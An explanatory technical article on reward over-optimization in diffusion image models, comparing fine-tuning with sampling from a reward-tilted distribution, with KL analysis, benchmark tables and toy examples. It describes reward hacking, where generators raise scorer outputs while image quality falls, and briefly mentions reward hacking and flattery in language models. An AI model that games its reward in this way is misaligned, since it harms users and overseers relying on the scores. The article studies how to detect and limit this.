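# Reward over-optimization when diffusion models are sampled from a reward-tilted distribution

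## What is a reward-tilted target, and what counts as over-optimizing a reward?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two families of models that turn a written prompt into a picture, work this way. Training on a large collection of images gives the model a probability distribution over images, so it produces some pictures often, others rarely, and most arrangements of pixels practically never. Users mostly want a narrower range of pictures than the training data contains, namely ones that look good or match what they asked for. Researchers have trained other networks, here called scorers, that take an image and return a number rating one of these qualities. That number can serve as a reward.

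Developers can get images with higher rewards in two ways. They can fine-tune the image model, retraining it to earn higher rewards. Or they can leave the pretrained model (the base model) unchanged and sample from it differently, favouring high-reward images in a proportion that a formula fixes in advance. The distribution this formula describes is the reward-tilted target. With either method, the reward can rise without the images getting better, which is called reward over-optimization or reward hacking. There is a serious argument that sampling from the tilted target should suffer less from this problem than fine-tuning does.

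### From noise to image

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that most later image models vary. Training begins in the easy direction, by spoiling images. Take a clean image x₀ and mix it with Gaussian noise ε, that is, an independent random number from a bell curve for every pixel value:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

As the step number t goes from 0 to 1,000, a_t, which sets how much of the original survives, falls from 1 to about 0.00004 with the paper's settings, so x₁₀₀₀ is almost pure noise. The network takes x_t and t as input and learns to predict the added noise ε, with squared error as the loss.

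Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampler subtracts a small part of that estimate, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise. After a thousand steps, the result is a finished image. Newer samplers need far fewer steps, and many current models work on a compressed version of the image that a decoder turns into pixels at the end, but neither change matters much here. The fresh noise matters because it allows the same half-finished image to still become many different pictures.

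A network that can guess the noise can also guess the finished picture. Solving the mixing formula for x₀, with the network's estimate ε̂ in place of the true noise, gives

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε̂) / √a_t

It is easy to misread what this x̂₀ is. Squared-error training pulls a network towards averages, so x̂₀ approximates the mean of all the clean images that could lie behind x_t, each weighted by how probable it is given x_t. Statisticians call this the posterior mean. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, reach it by another route, Tweedie's formula. For a noisy image x̃ = x₀ + σε, where p_σ is the distribution of such noisy images,

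E[x₀ | x̃] = x̃ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x̃)

The gradient points toward more probable noisy images. The best guess at the clean image is therefore the noisy image moved along the gradient, by an amount that grows with the noise variance σ².

Reward models are trained on finished images, so scoring an unfinished one requires predicting the final image. One such prediction is the posterior mean, the average of the clean images that the noisy one could become. It is a good prediction late in denoising, when only one image is still likely. Early on, the average may include a dog on a beach and a dog on a sofa, which produces a blur that resembles neither. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes the two usual ways to estimate the reward. One scores the posterior mean, which takes relatively little compute but can be badly biased when the noise is high. The other finishes the image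 several times and averages the scores, which requires a denoising run for each attempt. An estimate of the future reward from one or a few predicted clean images is called a plug-in estimate, and it is the source of much of the trouble with samplers.

### The scorers

Most of the popular scorers are built on CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. OpenAI trained them on captioned images from the web to place each image close to its caption in a shared space. CLIPScore uses CLIP without any further training and scores an image by how close it is to the prompt in that space, so the score isn't based on human preference ratings.

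The aesthetic predictor from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, has the opposite weakness. It uses only an image's CLIP representation to predict how people would rate the image on a scale from 1 to 10. It never receives the prompt, so an attractive image can still score highly when it doesn't match the prompt.

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all learned from people comparing images, and all three take the prompt as an input. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web app in which users typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie; a new image then replaced the loser. The team fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users. The score s(prompt, image) is again a closeness of text and image, but training fits it so that the probability of a user preferring image 1 to image 2 is

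exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

On test prompts, PickScore agreed with the users 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators who had not written the prompts. The LAION predictor agreed with the users 56.8% of the time, the same rate as guessing.

HPSv2 is another fine-tuned CLIP model. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports a training set of 798,090 human choices over 433,760 pairs of images, with prompts and images chosen to avoid the biases of earlier datasets. For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators judged images for 8,878 prompts from real users. They rated each image for its match to the text, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images, which yielded 136,892 compared pairs.

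These are not museum pieces. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, still steer towards PickScore and an aesthetic reward, on the recent FLUX.2-klein models.

### The tilted target

Simply asking for the highest reward is a bad idea, because it leaves the sampler free to go anywhere the scorer happens to give a large number. The usual remedy is to charge for leaving the base model, and the usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution q and the base model's distribution b it is

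KL(q ‖ b) = E_{x∼q} [ log q(x) − log b(x) ]

This measures how much more probable an image is under q than under b, on a log scale, averaged over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose the base model b paints 90% of its cars red and 10% blue, and q paints half of each. Then KL(q ‖ b) is 0.51, while KL(b ‖ q) is 0.37. KL(q ‖ b) mainly penalizes q for producing images that b hardly ever produces. It penalizes omissions much less. If q drops half of everything the base model draws and keeps the other half in its old proportions, KL(q ‖ b) is only log 2, about 0.69. A KL(q ‖ b) penalty therefore guards against strange images much better than it guards against a lack of variety.

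The objective is then expected reward minus the charge, with a temperature α that sets the price:

J(q) = E_{x∼q}[r(x)] − α KL(q ‖ b)

This problem has an exact solution, and the proof takes three lines. Define

π(x) = b(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z, where Z = E_{x∼b}[exp(r(x)/α)]

Z is just the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the argument needs it to be finite. Taking logs gives r(x) = α log π(x) − α log b(x) + α log Z. Substituting this for r in J makes the terms in log b cancel, which leaves

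J(q) = α log Z − α KL(q ‖ π)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals π. So the tilted target π is the unique best distribution, and a sampler that produces any other q falls short of the maximum by exactly α KL(q ‖ π). In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat this target as the common aim of nearly all methods that steer a diffusion model at sampling time.

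In the car example, suppose the scorer gives blue cars one point more than red ones. Under π, the odds of blue against red are the base odds, 1 to 9, times exp(1/α). Lowering α with the same scorer raises the share of blue cars from the base 10% to 11% at α = 10, 23% at α = 1, 45% at α = 0.5, and 94% at α = 0.2. At α = 0.1, almost no red cars remain. The tilt strength, β = 1/α, is a more natural parameter here because each extra point of reward multiplies an image's odds by exp(β).

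As α grows very large, exp(r/α) approaches 1 for every image and π approaches the base model. As α approaches zero, π concentrates on the highest-reward images among those to which the base model gives nonzero probability. This condition rules out almost no images, because a diffusion model adds Gaussian noise during sampling and so gives nearly every array of pixels some tiny density. In the limit, how likely an image is under the base model no longer matters, and the tilted target reduces to plain reward maximization.

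Sometimes there is a right value in between. Uehara and colleagues point out that if the reward is the log-probability that an image belongs to some class, and α = 1, then the tilt is Bayes' rule and π is exactly the base model's distribution of images of that class. PickScore nearly has a natural unit too. It is trained so that exp(s₁ − s₂) is the odds that a user prefers image 1 to image 2. With the raw score as reward and α = 1, two images that are equally likely under the base model would therefore be sampled in the same proportion as users would choose them. A rating from 1 to 10 has no such interpretation, so somebody has to choose the temperature, and a value that suits one scorer may be far too low for another whose scores vary more.

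### Drawing from it

Having the formula for π is a long way from having samples. For cars one could generate a thousand pictures and keep each with a probability proportional to exp(r/α). With a strong tilt and a rich base model, the images that π favours are so rare under b that nearly every draw goes to waste, so the steering has to begin while the image is still noisy. In principle there is an exact way to do that. Uehara and colleagues define the soft value of a noisy image as

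v(x_t) = α log E[ exp(r(x₀)/α) | x_t ]

where the average runs over all the ways in which the base model might finish x_t. If each denoising step favours its possible outcomes in proportion to exp(v/α), the finished images follow π exactly. Nobody can compute v for a real image model, though, and practical methods put some estimate v̂ in its place, often the reward of the predicted clean image.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a sampling method that tolerates imperfect estimates. It carries a set of partly denoised images, called particles, and repeats three operations. First, it generates proposals by having the base model, or a steered version of it, denoise every particle by one step. Second, it weights the particles. When the base model makes the proposals, a particle's weight is exp((v̂ after the step − v̂ before it)/α), so particles whose v̂ has just risen count for more. Third, it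 resamples, drawing a new set from the old one with replacement in proportion to the weights, which copies promising particles and drops poor ones. Resampling at every step would reduce variety unnecessarily, so implementations usually wait until the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², has fallen below a threshold. The effective sample size equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle holds all the weight. At the last step the image is fully denoised, so its actual reward replaces the estimate. The results therefore converge to π as the number of particles grows, even if the earlier estimates were poor. Large image models allow only a handful of particles, however, and with so few the results may not be close to π. Uehara and colleagues warn that as α approaches zero the effective sample size approaches 1, and a batch can consist of copies of one image.

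### What counts as over-optimization

In *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, Kim, Kim and Park (2025) say that fine-tuning tends to over-optimize, raising the target reward but sacrificing general image quality and diversity. They say that simple guidance, which nudges each denoising step along the gradient of a plug-in estimate, tends to under-optimize, so samples stay near the base model and the reward remains well below what the tilted target would give. Their SMC method, DAS, is the best-known attempt to get the benefits of the tilt without reward hacking.

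In a hypothetical example, someone asks for a red fox standing in snow and steers with the LAION predictor. The method would over-optimize if the score rose from 5.5 to 8 while the picture drifted into a glowing, painterly forest with the fox smudged or missing, and the next prompt produced much the same forest. It would under-optimize if it produced an ordinary snapshot of a fox that scored 5.6 after all the extra computation, when images from the true tilted target would average 6.5. The snapshot is a perfectly acceptable picture and fails only relative to the target the method was meant to sample from.

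Researchers cannot detect the first failure with the scorer used for steering, because its score is the one that rises. They therefore use a held-out reward, a scorer that played no part in the steering. Kim and colleagues steer with the aesthetic score or PickScore and then check the images with HPSv2 and ImageReward. If the held-out scores fall while the target score rises, something has gone wrong. If they rise too, that is a good sign but weaker evidence, because PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP and may well share mistakes.

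The term "reward hacking" is used in two ways. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) uses it for guidance that over-optimizes the reward at the expense of fidelity to the distribution the model learned, with the exact tilt, π, as the benchmark for how much reward is too much. A perfect sampler from π cannot reward hack in this sense. Ordinarily, the term means that the reward no longer tracks the quality it was supposed to measure, which can happen even with a perfect sampler if the scorer is wrong about images that are common under π. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether tilted sampling "solves" reward hacking comes from switching between these meanings. Here, over-optimization has the ordinary meaning, and failure to sample from π is treated as a separate problem.

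A bad steered image can have three different causes, each needing a different fix. First, the reward may be wrong. The LAION predictor cannot detect that the fox is missing, and no sampler can correct for that. The fix is a better scorer, and the evidence that the reward is wrong has to come from held-out rewards or from people. Second, the temperature α may be too low for the reward. A scorer that ranks ordinary photographs sensibly can still badly misjudge the rare images that a strong tilt favors, in which case the same scorer would have worked with a larger α. The first two causes are hard to separate completely, because how low the temperature can go depends on how wrong the scorer is and on which images.

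The remaining possibility is that the sampler never reached π. This question is better defined, because b, r and α determine π regardless of what people like. A sampler can miss π in either direction, by producing images with too little reward or images clustered more tightly around the highest-scoring ones than they would be under π. The direct test is to compare the sampler's output with π. This is possible for toy distributions, such as mixtures of a few Gaussians, where the tilted target has a closed form. For a text-to-image model under a strong tilt, nobody has a reliable set of samples from π, and a high target reward could mean that the sampler has reached π or overshot it.

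## How do fine-tuned image models over-optimize, and why was sampling expected to do better?

Researchers turned to tilted sampling because fine-tuning on the same scorers kept failing in similar ways. Scores rose while the images became more alike, drifted from the prompt or, in the worst runs, stopped showing anything recognizable. A popular but only partly correct explanation is that these failures come from the direction of the KL divergence that fine-tuning minimizes, and that direct sampling avoids them. How far this explanation holds affects how much improvement to expect from a sampler.

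### How training changes the weights

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) groups the early methods by how they use the reward. DDPO and DPOK use policy gradients, while DRaFT and AlignProp backpropagate the reward through the sampling process.

Policy gradients come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, set out how DDPO applies them to denoising. The state is the prompt c, the step number and the current noisy image. The action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only when the image is finished. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the weights θ is

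∇J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian, so its log-probability has a simple formula. Training generates a batch of images, scores them and changes the weights so that the steps behind high-scoring images become more probable. This doesn't require the scorer's gradient, so even an image's compressed file size can serve as a reward. DPOK works similarly but adds a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Newer methods in the GRPO family score each image relative to a group made from the same prompt, subtracting the group's mean from the raw score and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

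DRaFT and AlignProp treat the finished image as a differentiable function of the weights and the starting noise, and the score as a differentiable function of the image, so the chain rule gives the effect of every weight on the score. A policy gradient uses only one number from each image, whereas backpropagation also uses the direction in which every pixel should change to raise the score, so it needs far fewer images. But the scorer is itself a neural network, and pixel changes can raise its output without making the image look better to any viewer. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, describe these gradients as brittle and attribute severe over-optimization to them.

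### The collapses

When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with AlignProp, most of their training ended in unrecognizable images, even with a KL penalty. They had to use checkpoints from before the collapse for their comparisons.

Lee and colleagues report more complete results for the same base model. They trained it on the LAION aesthetic score with 40 simple animal prompts and used ImageReward as a held-out reward. They measured variety with LPIPS, a learned distance between pairs of images, so a higher average means a more varied set. The table shows means over three runs. TDPO and the two versions of DAV are later remedies for over-optimization.

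| Model | Aesthetic score (target) | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

DDPO and DRaFT over-optimized in the ordinary sense. The target score rose by 1.4 and 1.8 points while ImageReward fell by 0.6 and 0.7, and the pictures repeated the same backgrounds. These numbers understate the problem, because Lee and colleagues took both models from the last checkpoint before what they judged to be over-optimization. The runs also varied widely. For DDPO, the standard deviation of ImageReward across the three runs was 1.01, larger than the average drop, so the mean is a poor predictor of any single run.

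Fine-tuning doesn't always lead to over-optimization. Sheng and colleagues trained the same base model with DDPO on PickScore alone, and its scores on three other scorers also rose. In one setting, ImageReward went from 0.32 to 0.59, HPSv2 from 0.253 to 0.264 and the aesthetic score from 5.38 to 5.57. But the optimization was mild. PickScore itself rose from 20.69 to 21.17, and under its own formula that gap means users would prefer the new image about 62% of the time.

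### The remedies

TDPO (2024) keeps the reinforcement learning but tries to correct its biases, including primacy bias, a network's tendency to overfit to early training experience. In the runs by Lee and colleagues, TDPO nearly matched DDPO's aesthetic score and had a better ImageReward, but its images were the least varied of all the methods compared, so a method can evidently improve ImageReward and still lose diversity.

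Annealed importance guidance (2025) changes how one samples from a fine-tuned model without changing the model itself. Early denoising steps settle the composition and late steps settle the details, so the method relies on the base model early and shifts gradually to a model fine-tuned with DRaFT. In one version, the base model's share at step t of T is 1 − ((T − t)/T)², which is 100% at the start, 75% halfway through and zero at the end. Thirty-six people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing the results with plain DRaFT. Depending on the base model and scorer, 77% to 87% of the votes on diversity went to annealed importance guidance. It also led on quality in all four combinations of base model and scorer, while most votes on prompt alignment were ties. The method depends on each of the base model's compositions having a high-reward version nearby, which is plausible for changes of style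 but much less plausible for a request such as "three cups to the left of the plate".

DAV alternates between searching and training. In the search phase, the current model generates images with the help of reward guidance and particle selection. In the training phase, it learns to reproduce what the search found, by maximum likelihood. The training phase thus minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(found ‖ model), which penalizes omissions heavily. The table shows the effect: DAV has a higher aesthetic score than DRaFT, more variety and no loss in ImageReward. (The particle sampler DAS, with no training, matched DRaFT's aesthetic score at the base model's level of diversity.)

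DAV still lost variety relative to the base model, perhaps because each search tilts the current model rather than the original one. Ignoring a discount the method applies to early steps, if every round succeeded completely, the model's distribution after k rounds would be proportional to b(x) exp(k·r(x)/α). Ten rounds would then be equivalent to dividing the temperature by ten. DAV-KL, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, scored about a point lower on aesthetics than DAV but had more variety and the best ImageReward in the table.

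Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, return to KL-regularized reinforcement learning with SQDF, which estimates the long-run value of each denoising step and trains the model using the gradient of that estimate. A discount factor adjusts how much credit each step gets, and consistency models, which predict a clean image in very few steps, make the estimates more accurate. SQDF also keeps a replay buffer of earlier samples, so the model can keep learning from kinds of images it no longer produces. Kang and colleagues report that SQDF achieves higher target rewards while preserving diversity.

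### The mode-seeking argument

Kim and colleagues gave the best-known argument for sampling. By the identity in the previous section, fine-tuning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(q ‖ π). Minimizing it tends to be mode-seeking, meaning q concentrates on some clusters of probable images and neglects the rest. Fine-tuned models should therefore lose diversity and over-optimize. SMC, by contrast, converges to π, with every mode in the correct proportion.

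*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates mode-seeking with a single Gaussian fitted to a target with two peaks. Suppose the peaks are equal, lie at −5 and 5, and each have a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian that matches one peak exactly has a reverse KL of 0.69. A broad Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the whole target has a reverse KL of 3.7, because it puts much of its probability between the peaks, where the target has very little. The single-peak Gaussian is therefore the better fit under reverse KL. Under forward KL, KL(π ‖ q), the broad Gaussian is the better fit, with a value of 0.94 compared with 24.3 for the single-peak Gaussian.

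Kim and colleagues demonstrate the effect on points in a plane. They trained a small diffusion model on a mixture of Gaussians and used two rewards:

r(X, Y) = −X²/100 − Y²

r(X, Y) = −X² − (Y − 1)²/10

The first reward barely depends on horizontal position. Moving 5 units sideways from the origin lowers the reward by 0.25, while moving 5 units up lowers it by 25, so several clusters in a horizontal row can still have high rewards. The second reward is much higher in a vertical strip around X = 0 and slightly higher at heights near 1.

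Toy problems like this one have a known answer. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) derives it for a reward −‖x − c‖², which falls off equally in all directions from a point c. With τ² = α/2, tilting a Gaussian peak with centre μ and variance σ² gives another Gaussian peak, with

new variance = σ²τ² / (σ² + τ²)

new centre = (μτ² + cσ²) / (σ² + τ²)

For example, if σ² = 0.5 and α = 1, each peak moves halfway towards c and its variance halves. Peaks far from c lose most of their weight, but none disappears. Kim and colleagues use rewards with different strengths in the two directions, so the same formulas apply to each coordinate with its own τ².

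They scored each method by the earth mover's distance between its samples and samples from the target. This is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. Reinforcement learning and direct backpropagation both missed some of the target's clusters. Simple guidance ended with low rewards. DAS found all the clusters and had the smallest earth mover's distance under both rewards. It also came closest to the target on a three-dimensional Swiss roll, a rolled-up sheet of points.

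This demonstration may not explain every collapse seen on real images. A model that perfectly reproduces one mode of π and ignores the others will produce pictures with less variety, but each will be as good as a picture from π. Mode-seeking can therefore explain why every animal appears before the same background, but it can't explain unrecognizable images unless π itself contains them.

### Does reverse KL really cause the collapse?

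The same identity implies that the direction of the divergence can't be the whole cause. If the model can represent any distribution and training finds the best one, the result is π, with all its modes. Something else has to prevent the model from reaching π.

Some papers overstate the difference between the two directions of KL. Collapsing onto one of two equal modes gives a reverse KL of log 2, the 0.69 from the example with the peaks, but *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a newer fine-tuning method, says that a model can collapse to a single mode under reverse KL without penalty. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a KL divergence of δ can't differ by more than √(δ/2) in the probability of any event. The inequality holds for both orders of the arguments, so a small reverse KL guarantees diversity in the same way as a small forward KL. *TMPO* derives this guarantee for forward KL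 but denies that reverse KL offers one.

One possible obstacle is a limited model family. In the example with two peaks, the single Gaussian could not match both because it has only one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from language, using bigram models, which generate each symbol based only on the previous one. With a weak KL penalty, training produced models whose outputs were valid 99.6% of the time but whose total variation distance from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70. Another bigram model had a distance of only 0.36, so the objective led training away from a better approximation within the same family.

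Diffusion models are far more flexible than that. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) suggests that this flexibility may weaken the mode-seeking tendency, though the choice of divergence can still matter in practice. Fine-tuning often changes only a small set of added weights, which reduces the flexibility, but a model that already draws dogs on beaches and dogs on sofas should still be able to draw both.

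A simpler cause is that some of these methods have no KL term. Basic DDPO maximizes only expected reward, and so do DRaFT and AlignProp unless someone adds a penalty. A model does this best by producing only the highest-scoring image for each prompt, since any other image lowers the average. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that the pressure to collapse comes from the expected reward and a KL penalty only opposes it. Kim and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to these methods, because none of them minimizes a divergence from π. Stopping training early limits the damage, but the resulting model depends on when training happened to stop.

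Where a penalty exists, it may be too small to preserve variety. A model that drops half of π's probability and keeps the rest in proportion loses only α log 2 on the objective. Kim and colleagues used α = 0.01 when they ran DAS on the aesthetic score, which makes the loss 0.007 points. The aesthetic scores of the three DRaFT runs in Lee and colleagues' experiments had a standard deviation of 0.22, about thirty times as much. An optimizer would have to be very precise for a loss of 0.007 to stop it from dropping half of the probability.

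A small α also changes the target. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from mathematics and from experiments on language and chemistry models that mode coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards relative to the base probabilities, and much less on the direction of the KL. Weak penalties tend to specify targets with only one mode. At α = 0.01, two compositions that are equally probable under the base model but differ by 0.05 in aesthetic score have odds of about 148 to 1 under π. A model that draws only the higher-scoring one therefore very nearly meets the objective, and an exact sampler would also draw it almost every time.

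Limited exploration is another possible cause. This kind of reinforcement learning is on-policy, so it trains on images from the current model. Once the model rarely generates a mode, it gets little signal to bring that mode back. A mode with a probability of 0.1% is absent from about three in four batches of 256 images, the batch size Kim and colleagues used.

*DOHF* (2026) shows how much the choice of training samples can matter. Its toy base model has two clusters, one with 99% of the probability and one with 1%, and the reward is the probability that a point belongs to the rare cluster. Off-policy guidance, which did not collect new samples from the improving model, raised the rare cluster's share from 1.12% to 14.88% in 2,000 updates. An online method that did collect them reached 100% in 200 updates. So on-policy sampling can also speed up the discovery of a rare, high-reward mode.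 But 100% is not necessarily the correct share, which depends on α. With a reward that runs from 0 to 1, the exact tilted target gives the rare cluster 2.7% at α = 1 and 99.5% at α = 0.1.

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues went back to the Gaussian mixtures and kept the reverse KL objective, but varied the network's starting weights and its form. The weights were either pretrained or random, and the network was either plain or had the target's gradient built in, in the form NN₁(x, t) + NN₂(t)·∇log π(x), where NN₁ and NN₂ are small networks. Only the combination of random weights and the built-in gradient found all the modes, although DAS still had a smaller earth mover's distance. This shows that reverse KL alone doesn't produce the collapse, and that the starting weights and the form of the network matter too. Kim and colleagues interpret the result as a special difficulty of fine-tuning,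 since a fine-tuned model can at first generate only what the pretrained model generates. That is fair, but their sampler starts from the same pretrained model, and with few particles it may overlook rare modes as well.

### Adjoint Matching as a test case

Adjoint Matching (Domingo-Enrich et al., 2025) is a good test because it fine-tunes a model towards the same tilted target. It adds a learned correction to every denoising step and penalizes each correction according to its size. The total penalty equals the KL divergence between the corrected model's denoising paths and the base model's, so this is again a reverse KL objective. To train the corrections, the method propagates the reward's gradient backwards from the finished image to each noisy image along the way, then fits the corrections to the result by regression.

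Penalizing whole paths brings a complication. Fine-tuning changes the denoising steps but normally leaves the distribution of the starting noise x_T as it was. The best model then reweights the possible images separately for each starting noise:

q*(x₀ | x_T) ∝ b(x₀ | x_T) exp(r(x₀)/α)

If the starting noise carries no information about the final image, q* equals π. If the starting noise completely determines the image, there is nothing left to reweight, and q* equals the base model. In the previous section's car example with α = 0.5, the share of blue cars would be 45% in the first case and stay at 10% in the second. Adjoint Matching therefore uses a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds enough fresh noise during sampling to make the final image independent of the starting noise. A fine-tuning method without such a schedule can miss π even if it optimizes its objective perfectly.

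Lee and colleagues, whose DAV competes with Adjoint Matching, say that Adjoint Matching and a related method improve performance and mitigate over-optimization, but that both need a differentiable reward. *Time-Reversed BSDEs for Accurate Gradient Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested Adjoint Matching on a one-dimensional model with two peaks, where the tilted target is known. As the task became harder, Adjoint Matching fell behind the paper's own method. That method also fine-tunes the model, though it adjusts the distribution of the starting noise as well. The toy result therefore suggests that the gap comes from how the model is trained, not from a flaw shared by all fine-tuning. In *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2025), Kawata, Oko and colleagues prove convergence for a method that optimizes the distribution directly.

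Fine-tuning can thus target the reward-tilted distribution too, so sampling's more certain advantage is flexibility. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* points out that fine-tuning ties a reward to one model checkpoint, so developers have to repeat the run for every new model, reward or version. With a sampler, they can change the scorer or the temperature from one image to the next, but every image takes extra computation.

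## If the sampler were exact, could the reward still be hacked?

The reward could still be hacked, because π depends on the scorer and not on what people think of the images. But the damage is predictable when the sampler is exact. Two identities give the rates at which reward and quality change as the tilt gets stronger, and a bound limits how common any kind of image can become.

### How reward and quality respond to the tilt

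Write the target as a function of the tilt strength β = 1/α:

π_β(x) = b(x) exp(βr(x)) / Z(β)

Now take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to β. The term log b(x) drops out, βr(x) becomes r(x), and the derivative of log Z(β) is the average reward under π_β. So

d/dβ log π_β(x) = r(x) − E_π[r]

An image gains probability while its reward is above the current average, and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. For the average of any quantity f(x) it follows that

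d/dβ E_π[f] = E_π[ f(x) (r(x) − E_π[r]) ] = Cov_π(f, r)

When f = r, the right-hand side is the variance of the reward under π. Variance is never negative, so the mean reward rises with β as long as images from π differ in reward.

Let h(x) be the true quality of an image, as a careful judge would rate it. As β increases, mean quality changes at the rate Cov_π(h, r). It rises while higher-scoring images tend to be better, and starts to fall when the covariance turns negative. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold. The KL divergence from the base model does not reveal the threshold, because it grows at the rate β·Var_π(r) on both sides.

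The covariance has to come from images that the tilted target produces, which may look quite unlike the base model's. Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, do give an exact formula for the total change that uses only the base model:

E_π[h] − E_b[h] = Cov_b(h, w), where w(x) = exp(βr(x)) / Z(β)

For a weak tilt, the change in expected quality is roughly β·Cov_b(h, r). If the scorer and quality have a positive covariance among the base model's own images, a weak enough tilt therefore improves quality, even if the scorer is inaccurate on other images. But this approximation can't predict the β at which quality stops improving, because for larger β the weights w depend heavily on rare images with extreme scores.

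The same identity applies to whole categories of images. If f is 1 for images in a category A and 0 otherwise, the log-probability of A changes at the rate E_π[r | A] − E_π[r]. Suppose the scorer overrates images in A. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that lowering the tilt strength slows the drift into such a region but isn't guaranteed to reverse it. To guarantee a reversal, the reward must include some information about which images belong to A.

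### Three kinds of image

A base model makes three kinds of image. Ordinary images have probability 0.9, reward 5 and quality 5. Good images have probability 0.099, reward 6 and quality 6. Exploits have probability 0.001 and reward 8, but quality 2. Under the tilt, the three probabilities are proportional to 0.9, 0.099·exp(β) and 0.001·exp(3β).

| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Mean reward | Mean quality |
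|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 5.28 | 5.18 |
| 2 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 5.95 | 4.76 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 18.1% | 73.7% | 7.39 | 2.97 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 7.92 | 2.14 |

Quality peaks at β ≈ 1.07, when exploits are only 2% of the images. Someone looking through a few dozen samples there would probably see nothing wrong. By β ≈ 1.57, quality has fallen back to the base model's level, even though the mean reward has risen to 5.54. The share of good images peaks just past β = 2, where the mean reward reaches 6. After that, good images score below average, and the tilt shrinks their share toward zero, as it does for ordinary images.

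The scorer is the same in every row, but its correlation with quality falls from 0.82 among the base model's images to zero at the peak and −0.75 at β = 2. The flaw is hard to find in advance because a batch of 1,000 images from the base model has a 37% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the scorer would look perfect.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a similar model with one good output and K bad ones. The bad outputs have a total base probability of ε, and the scorer overrates each of them by a margin γ relative to the good one. They make up half of the tilted distribution at

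β = (1/γ) log((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 3, the threshold is about 2.3. Making the bad outputs a thousand times rarer only raises it to 4.6, because it depends on the logarithm of their rarity. A better base model therefore improves safety less than one might expect.

The paper also calculates how many human labels it would take to repair the scorer if each label corrects the score of one output. With 100 bad outputs and ε = 0.001, about 70,000 labels on samples from the base model would still leave at least a dozen bad outputs uncorrected, with 95% confidence. About 1,500 labels would correct them all if the samples came from the paper's "envelope" distribution, which covers the outputs that a plausible correction of the reward might favour. In language-model experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, reward hacking persisted after base-model samples were labelled but decreased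 when the labels were on envelope samples.

Mean quality can change direction more than once as β increases. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one turning point under tilting and related methods, but the theorem is too strong as stated because it allows any bounded measure of quality. If the example also includes some images with reward 12, quality 9 and a base probability of one in a billion, mean quality still peaks near β = 1 and falls to 3.6 at β = 3, but it reaches 8.3 at β = 4. The theorem's conclusion does hold if the average quality of images at each reward level turns at most once as the reward increases. That may be common in practice, but it is an assumption about the scorer.

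### How much the base model protects

A tilt reweights what the base model already makes, so it can't produce a rare kind of image very often without a large increase in that kind's probability. For any category A,

π_β(A) / b(A) = E_b[exp(βr) | A] / Z ≤ exp(βr_max) / Z ≤ exp(β(r_max − r̄))

where r_max is the highest possible reward and r̄ is the base model's mean reward. The last step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average.

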